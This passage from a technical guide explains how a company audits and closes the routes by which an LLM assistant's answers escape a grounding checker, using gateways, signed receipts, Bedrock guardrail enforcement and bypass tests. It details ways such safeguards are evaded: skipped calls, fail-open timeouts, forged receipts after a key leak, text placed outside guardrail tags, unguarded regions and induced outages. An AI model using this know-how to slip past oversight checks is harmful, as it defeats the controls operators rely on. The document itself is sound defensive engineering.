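Without the "Not tested" entry, a reader might count the four "Held, no verdict" results as successes. The company can see from the assumptions what would undermine the result. If someone later finds another account that can call the model, the list of routes is incomplete, and the auditor has to trace what that account does.

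The version and date limit how long the result stays valid. If the team that maintains the network library releases version 3.0 in October, the September result no longer applies to the running system, even if nobody has changed the assistant's own code.

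## Closing the routes and keeping them closed

The benefits company has four faults to repair. The nightly digest and the old mobile API never call the checker, the staff console can skip it, and the shared handler releases an answer when the checker takes longer than two seconds. The company can repair each fault where it occurs, or it can change the system so that unchecked text cannot leave it. The second approach takes more work, but it can also stop unchecked text on routes that nobody has found yet.

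### Five repairs

The quickest way to fix the digest is to add the missing call, so that the job sends each text to the checker and emails it only if it passes. The slow-checker fault needs an equally small change. The handler should release an answer only if the result is "pass", instead of holding it only if the result is "fail". Neither change protects any other route, and the next developer who writes a scheduled job may also leave out the call.

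The company can delete the old mobile API because nobody uses it, but it should first look for rare callers, such as a yearly report. It should then remove the server, its address and the account it uses to call the model. If it removes only the address, someone could bring the API back by running an old deployment script. Afterwards, a tester should confirm that the address no longer responds and that the account can't reach the model.

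A third option is to force all model traffic through one gateway that runs the check. The digest, the old API and the console would then receive checked answers whatever their own code does. AWS extended such a gateway in June 2026. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), guardrails can examine the inputs of every call the gateway passes to a tool, agent or model, and the outputs of every authorized action. However, Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, a developer's account of trying the feature, lists only safeguards for harmful content, prompt attacks and sensitive information, so a company that wanted a grounding check would have to run it elsewhere.

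Network rules can stop applications from bypassing a gateway. The company can also give the model credential only to the gateway. The digest and the old API have their own accounts, so both would stop working once the company withdrew those accounts. Nobody had noticed that the digest skipped the check, but staff would notice by morning if it stopped arriving.

Both gateway repairs check the text as it leaves the model, so they don't cover changes that a person or a second model makes afterwards. The fifth repair covers those changes because the release point rejects any text that arrives without proof that it passed.

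| Repair | Faults it ends | What the company still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Add the missing call | The digest, or whichever route gets the call | Every developer who writes or edits a route |
| Delete the entrance | The old mobile API | Anyone who could restore it |
| Send all model traffic through one gateway | The digest, the old API and "skip check"; also the slow checker, if the gateway holds answers without a verdict | The network rules, the gateway's settings and any program that changes the text afterwards |
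| Give only the gateway the model credential | The same as the gateway | The gateway's settings, later changes to the text, anyone who can issue a credential, and staff who could use another model provider |
| Demand proof at the release point | All four, if all three release points demand it | The checker and its signing key, the code at each release point, and the list of release points |

The company can combine these. Deleting the old API takes little time and leaves two release points to rebuild instead of three.

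### How a receipt works

The proof is a receipt, a signed record that a particular text passed the check. The checker signs it with a private key that no other program has. A release point confirms the signature with the matching public key, which can't create signatures.

Suppose the model writes "You can carry over five days with your manager's written approval."

1. The handler sends the question, the source passages and the answer to the checker, as it does now.
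2. If the answer passes, the checker computes one hash from the answer and another from the passages. It puts both in a record that also names the passages, the version of the checking policy (the thresholds and the approved documents) and an expiry time, perhaps ten minutes away.
3. The checker signs the record and returns it to the handler. This is the receipt.
4. The handler passes the answer and the receipt to the reply function.
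5. The reply function computes the hash of the text it is about to send. It also reads the named passages from the company's document store and computes their hash.
6. It sends the answer only if both hashes match, the signature is genuine, the policy version is current and the receipt has not expired. Otherwise, the employee sees the preset message.

Step 5 reads the passages again, so the hash no longer matches if the company rewrote the leave policy after the check. The second reading also stops a program from getting a usable receipt by submitting the answer as its own source, because that text isn't in the document store. A genuine but irrelevant passage, such as the Irish office's policy, would still match.

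A tester can try six cases at each release point.

| What arrives | Correct response |
|---|---|
| An approved text with its receipt | Release |
| The same text without a receipt | Refuse |
| The text with one word changed | Refuse |
| The text with an expired receipt | Refuse |
| The text with a receipt from an earlier policy version | Refuse |
| The text with a receipt signed by a different key | Refuse |

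Formatting can cause false refusals. If the email function adds a footer before it computes the hash, its hash will never match the checker's. The checker and the release point have to hash the same form of the text, and no program may change the text afterwards.

Requiring a receipt at every release point would end all four faults. The digest job has no receipt, so the email function would block its text, and the old API's reply function would block unchecked replies in the same way. The handler also has no receipt to pass on when "skip check" is on or the checker is slow. If the company changes only the shared reply function, it will fix those last two faults, but the digest and old API faults will remain because each has its own release point.

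A receipt would also have stopped the one-line email that turned 18 weeks of parental leave into 18 months, because the summary's hash differs from the approved answer's. The company would have to check each such summary as a new answer before sending it. The company would also have to give up streaming, because the reply function can't send the first word until the checker has judged the whole text.

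*ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) applies a similar design to the actions of AI agents. An approval service signs a pass for one exact action, and a gate recomputes the action's hash just before the software carries it out. Each pass works only once. When Wang had eight attempts compete for a single pass, the gate accepted one. Reusing a receipt for an answer about leave would do little harm, but if the benefits assistant could file leave requests, a program that reused a receipt might book the same five days twice.

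In an experiment with 4,800 file uploads, 95% of the uploads that already had a pass cleared the final check within about 10 or 11 milliseconds, depending on the load. That figure covers only the last step, and preparing passes in advance made the whole process slower on average.

### If the signing key leaks

Anyone with the private key can write a receipt for any text. The signature would be genuine, so a stolen key would open every release point, whereas a missing call to the checker opens only one route. The expiry time would offer no protection because the forger chooses it.

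The company can keep the signing key in a separate service that signs records for the checker without revealing the key. An intruder who took control of the checker could still request signatures, but couldn't copy the key and use it elsewhere. The company also has to protect the public key at each release point, because anyone who can replace it with their own can forge records that the release point will accept, without stealing the signing key.

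The checker has a verdict on record for every receipt it issued, but none for forged receipts. If the company finds a forgery, it replaces both keys and sets the release points to reject the old key. Any unused receipts then become invalid, so the checker has to re-examine the answers they were issued for.

An unsigned receipt is much weaker than a signed one. In Wang's research system, the gate verifies a signed pass, but the service that performs the upload receives only an unsigned receipt from the caller and checks that its fields match the request. Wang points out that a malicious holder of the service's shared credential could make up those fields. A release point that accepts a "passed: yes" field has the same weakness.

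### How Amazon Bedrock took the choice away from callers

Amazon Bedrock at first let each request include a guardrail or leave it out. AWS's *Set up permissions to use Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* still gives a sample policy that allows this. The policy lets a program call models and use a guardrail, but does not make the first permission conditional on using the guardrail, so a developer can call models without one.

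On 18 March 2025, AWS gave administrators a way to make the guardrail compulsory. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (AWS, 2025) introduced a condition for permission policies that names a particular guardrail, and Bedrock rejects any model call that doesn't specify it. The sample policies in a longer AWS post, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces IAM Policy-based enforcement to deliver safe AI interactions*, combine the permission with an explicit denial, which overrides any broader permission the user may have.

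The longer post also lists three limitations. The first concerns input tags, which let a caller mark the parts of a prompt that the guardrail should examine. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* explains that developers may want to leave out their own instructions and trusted search results, because examining less text improves performance and reduces cost. A user could hide harmful text from the guardrail by putting it outside the tags. The guardrail would still examine the model's whole response, so this limitation matters more for filters on prompts than for a grounding check.

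The second limitation affects Bedrock services that make several model calls on a user's behalf. One of them, RetrieveAndGenerate, looks up documents and writes an answer from them, much as the benefits assistant does. Some of its internal calls don't include the required guardrail, so Bedrock refuses them and the service breaks. AWS advises companies to use separate roles, one for direct model calls with a guardrail and another for these services. The second role has to allow calls without the guardrail, so an auditor should check who can use it.

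The third limitation was that a company couldn't share one guardrail across accounts, because Bedrock did not yet support the required permissions. Each account therefore needed its own guardrail and policies.

AWS removed that restriction when it let administrators impose one guardrail across an account or a whole organization. Documentation from January 2026 described the feature as a preview. On 3 April, AWS announced its general availability in every commercial and US government region where Guardrails is available (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards*, 2026). The supported filters include grounding checks. Administrators have to use a fixed version of the guardrail, which member accounts can't edit, and Bedrock blocks deletion of any guardrail that an enforcement setting uses.

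AWS's *AccountEnforcedGuardrailOutputConfiguration* now marks the preview's input-tag setting, which offered "honor" or "ignore", as deprecated and lists a newer control. The new control has separate settings for system prompts and messages. Each can be "comprehensive", which ignores the tags, or "selective", which obeys them. Both settings default to "comprehensive".

The "selective" setting works differently for messages and system prompts. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policies*, if a request contains no tags, the guardrail examines all of the messages but none of the system prompt. The sample policy on that page sets system prompts to "selective", so an administrator who copies it will leave untagged system prompts unexamined. This newer sample, like the one in the preview, is more permissive than it needs to be.

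Administrators also have to create a separate guardrail in each region and name that region in the policy. If the benefits company did this only for Virginia, a developer who called a model in Frankfurt would get an unguarded answer. The company can prevent this by blocking model calls in regions it doesn't use. It should also review the list of excluded models. Some exclusions are necessary because models that convert text into numbers for searching don't support guardrails, and Bedrock returns an error if it tries to apply one.

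To verify enforcement, AWS tells administrators to make a model call from a member account and look for guardrail information in the response. This confirms that the guardrail ran. The company deploying the model also needs to test the guardrail with a deliberately bad answer, because the grounding filter may report the answer without blocking it.

If all the assistant's model calls went to Bedrock, this enforcement would apply a guardrail to the digest and the old API without any change to their code. The grounding check would still require each program to mark its source passages, which neither does. Bedrock also can't check what happens to the answer after the model call.

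### Why watching traffic is not enough

Companies often run a new gate in observe-only mode first, where it records the answers it would have refused but lets everything through. Suppose the benefits company does this for a month and the gate marks 600 of 40,000 answers as refusals. All 600 still reached people, even though the log looks like evidence of a working gate. The log also has no record of answers that bypassed the gate.

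Wang likewise notes that observing traffic can uncover missing connections and misinterpreted actions but can't show that the gate prevented anything. To enforce its decisions before actions take effect, a gate has to mediate every route, including retries, other credentials, direct calls to the destination, and background programs. Wang recommends testing this with two attempts that should both fail: calling the destination directly with the agent's real credentials, and stopping the gate and then trying to perform the action through another program.

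The benefits company could run the first test by logging in as the digest job and trying to send an email without a receipt. For the second, it would switch off the checker and try every entrance. Wang says the research system would not meet this requirement if a hostile user held its shared credential.

The results in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) also depend on complete mediation. The paper describes a system that controls what an AI agent can do after reading text that an attacker may have written. Before the agent changes a file or sends a message, a gate compares the action with a manifest, which records the exact action, its authorization, the policy version and the state of the target. Any later change alters the manifest's hash and stops the action. In 400 trials on software repositories, Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorized action passing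 the gate, and the agent completed 231 tasks safely.

Santos-Grueiro states that such a result is meaningful only for actions that enter the gate, so a company must send every kind of action through it and block the alternatives. The paper gives a bypass check for each kind. For files, the tester confirms that a program can't use the operating system's file functions directly. For network requests, the tester confirms that every other program that can contact the same service needs the same approval. An owner could write a similar list for a validation gate, with one attempt to bypass it for each release point.

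Even with complete mediation, the gate depends on parts that must be trusted, including the computer that runs it, the code that decides which actions are acceptable, and the policy. Santos-Grueiro's audit of the policies for 24 types of endpoint found 18 problems, nine of them severe. In some places, for example, the policy accepted approval expressed in ordinary language, which an attacker could have written. No problem that would block use of those policies remained at the end of the audit, but Santos-Grueiro advises reviewing any policy that someone else writes.

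Observation is still a sensible first stage. The benefits company could have its release points record missing receipts for a few weeks to find legitimate programs that refusals would break, and then start refusing whatever lacks a receipt. Until then, it can't claim that the gate blocks anything.

### The cost of failing closed

A gate that fails closed withholds answers from users whenever the checker fails. Suppose the assistant produces 40,000 answers a month, 5% of them unsupported, and the checker is unavailable 0.5% of the time. About 200 answers a month would be produced while the checker is unavailable. If the gate fails open, about 10 unsupported answers go out unchecked. If it fails closed, it stops those 10 but also withholds about 190 supported answers.

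Let b be the share of answers that are unsupported, h the harm done by releasing one of them, and d the cost of withholding a good one. Failing closed does less damage when

b × h > (1 − b) × d, or h ÷ d > (1 − b) ÷ b

With b at 5%, the right-hand side is 19. A spoiled holiday booking probably does more than 19 times the harm of having to ask a colleague, so the benefits assistant should fail closed. A model that made fewer mistakes would weaken the case, because with b at 1%, a wrong answer would have to do 99 times as much harm.

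This comparison assumes that outages happen by chance. If someone can cause one, for example by sending hundreds of long questions until the checker slows down, a gate that fails open gives them a bypass whenever they want it, and the 5% average no longer applies. For payments and irreversible actions, the gate should fail closed regardless of the average.

Repairing the shared handler creates an availability problem. If the checker takes longer than two seconds on 10% of requests, the repaired handler will withhold those answers, or 4,000 a month. Employees will complain, and someone may restore the old behaviour. The company should therefore raise the time limit, perhaps to eight seconds, and run a second copy of the checker before it makes the handler fail closed. It can also make the preset message more useful by including the retrieved policy passages, which employees can safely read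 even when the model's answer hasn't been checked, because the company wrote them.

Strict gates can stop useful work even when every part is running. Of Santos-Grueiro's 400 trials, 73 ended because the software couldn't interpret the agent's proposed action and 61 because the action lacked authorization for its effect. The paper doesn't report how many of those 134 would have succeeded without the gate.

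AWS warns that a malformed guardrail identifier in an organization-wide policy will make every Bedrock call fail in the accounts the policy covers. In its announcement of the feature, AWS says an incorrect identifier can also leave safeguards unenforced, so a mistake may not always block calls. AWS recommends attaching a new policy to a few accounts first.

### Emergency exemptions

Sometimes a company decides that people need answers even though the checker is down. If it has no procedure for this, an engineer under pressure may remove the check from the code and forget to put it back. Wang accepts that an emergency path can be legitimate if using it requires separately authenticated authority, each use is recorded, and its scope is explicit. Hiding such a path in ordinary retry code defeats the gate, and the network library's two-second limit had much the same effect.

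The benefits company could adopt these rules:

- A named manager who doesn't work on the assistant approves the exemption with a separate login.
- The exemption covers one entrance and ends automatically after four hours.
- Each answer released under it has a label that tells the reader nobody has checked it.
- When the checker returns, it examines every answer released in the meantime, and the company corrects the bad ones.
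- A tester sends a planted failure after the exemption ends, to confirm that the gate is working again.

Receipts make these rules easier to enforce. Once the manager approves an exemption, a separate service can sign a different kind of receipt, marked "unchecked", which expires with the exemption. The release points accept it only for the entrance named on it. Nobody has to switch off the verification, and the record of releases shows which answers went out unchecked.

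Suppose the checker fails on the last day for choosing a health plan, and the manager exempts web chat for four hours. In that time the assistant releases 900 labelled answers. If 5% of them are unsupported and the checker catches 98% of those, it will reject about 44 once it is working again and checks them, and the company can write to those employees the same afternoon. The company can do this only if it has kept the answers, the sources and the recipients' names.

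The console's "skip check" option can work the same way. A support worker investigating a complaint would request an exemption for that case, see the raw answer with its label, and lose access when the exemption expired.

### Keeping the routes closed

A developer can open a new route at any time, so the company needs tests that run without an auditor. The first should run during every build, the automated process that turns code into a running system. The company keeps a list of approved entrances, each with an owner and a planted-failure test. The build test extracts the web addresses and scheduled jobs from the code and compares them with this list. If a developer adds a third version of the mobile API without listing it, the build fails with an error that identifies the missing entry.

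This test covers only the code it scans, and another team keeps the digest's code, so the company should run the same comparison on the accounts that may call the model. For Bedrock, a rule such as Datadog's can flag new permissions that allow a model call without a guardrail. The build must also treat a skipped test as a failure, because some build services count skipped tests as passes.

In the second test, a program sends a planted failure each week through every entrance of a separate copy that runs the same versions as the live system. It also tests how the copy behaves when the checker refuses connections and when it never replies. On the live system, the program can send the six receipt cases to each release point, addressed to a test mailbox or test account. The text can be harmless and true, because the release point should refuse the five bad cases for their receipts, not their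 content. If a release point accepts any of those five, the program alerts the person responsible for that release point.

The third test compares what left the system with what passed the check. Suppose the company has repaired the handler, and its release points are recording receipts but not yet requiring them. Over three months, the mail and web servers record 120,000 releases, and 116,400 match a receipt. The other 3,600 are only 3% of the total, and a manager might attribute them to lost records.

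Sorting them by time and sender shows that all 3,600 came from the digest's account and left through the mail server shortly after two in the morning, 40 a night for 90 nights. The digest goes out in 40 versions, one for each office. The match rate is therefore zero for the digest and 100% for every other route, so the company should calculate it separately for each release point.

As with a random sample, the list of releases has to come from the destinations. Wang notes that a gate's record shows that an action was permitted but doesn't prove that it happened. In one test, Wang stopped the program just after the gate had used up a pass, so the record existed before the upload happened. A company that counted these records as releases would miss differences between what was permitted and what happened.

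The company should also check that each receipt has a matching release and a matching verdict in the checker's records. If the release is missing, a program may have crashed or an employee may have closed the page. If the verdict is missing, someone may have forged the receipt. None of these comparisons would find the old mobile API, which carries no traffic, so the company still needs the inventory and the planted failures.

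### When to audit again

Some changes can make the last audit's conclusions wrong even if every scheduled test still passes, because those tests cover only the routes and conditions someone has listed.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new entrance or release point, including one that comes with a merger or a supplier's product | Trace the route back from the release point and test it under all five conditions |
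| A new step after the check, such as translation, shortening or a template | Compare the released text with the text on the receipt |
| A new version of the handler, the network library, the web framework or the gateway | Run the planted failures, including the checker that never replies |
| A new model provider, account or region | Rebuild the list of accounts that can call a model and review the provider's enforcement settings |
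| New thresholds, a new product tier or new source documents | Send planted failures straight to the checker and confirm that they fail by a wide margin |
| A new person or program with access to the signing key, the model credential or the exemption procedure | Review who can bypass the gate |
| A release without a receipt, or a bypass with a cause nobody had considered | Search every route for the same cause |

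Suppliers can change a default or retire a setting without any edit by the customer, as AWS did with its control for input tags. The company should therefore also set a date for the next audit, perhaps in a year for an internal assistant and in three months for a system that makes payments.
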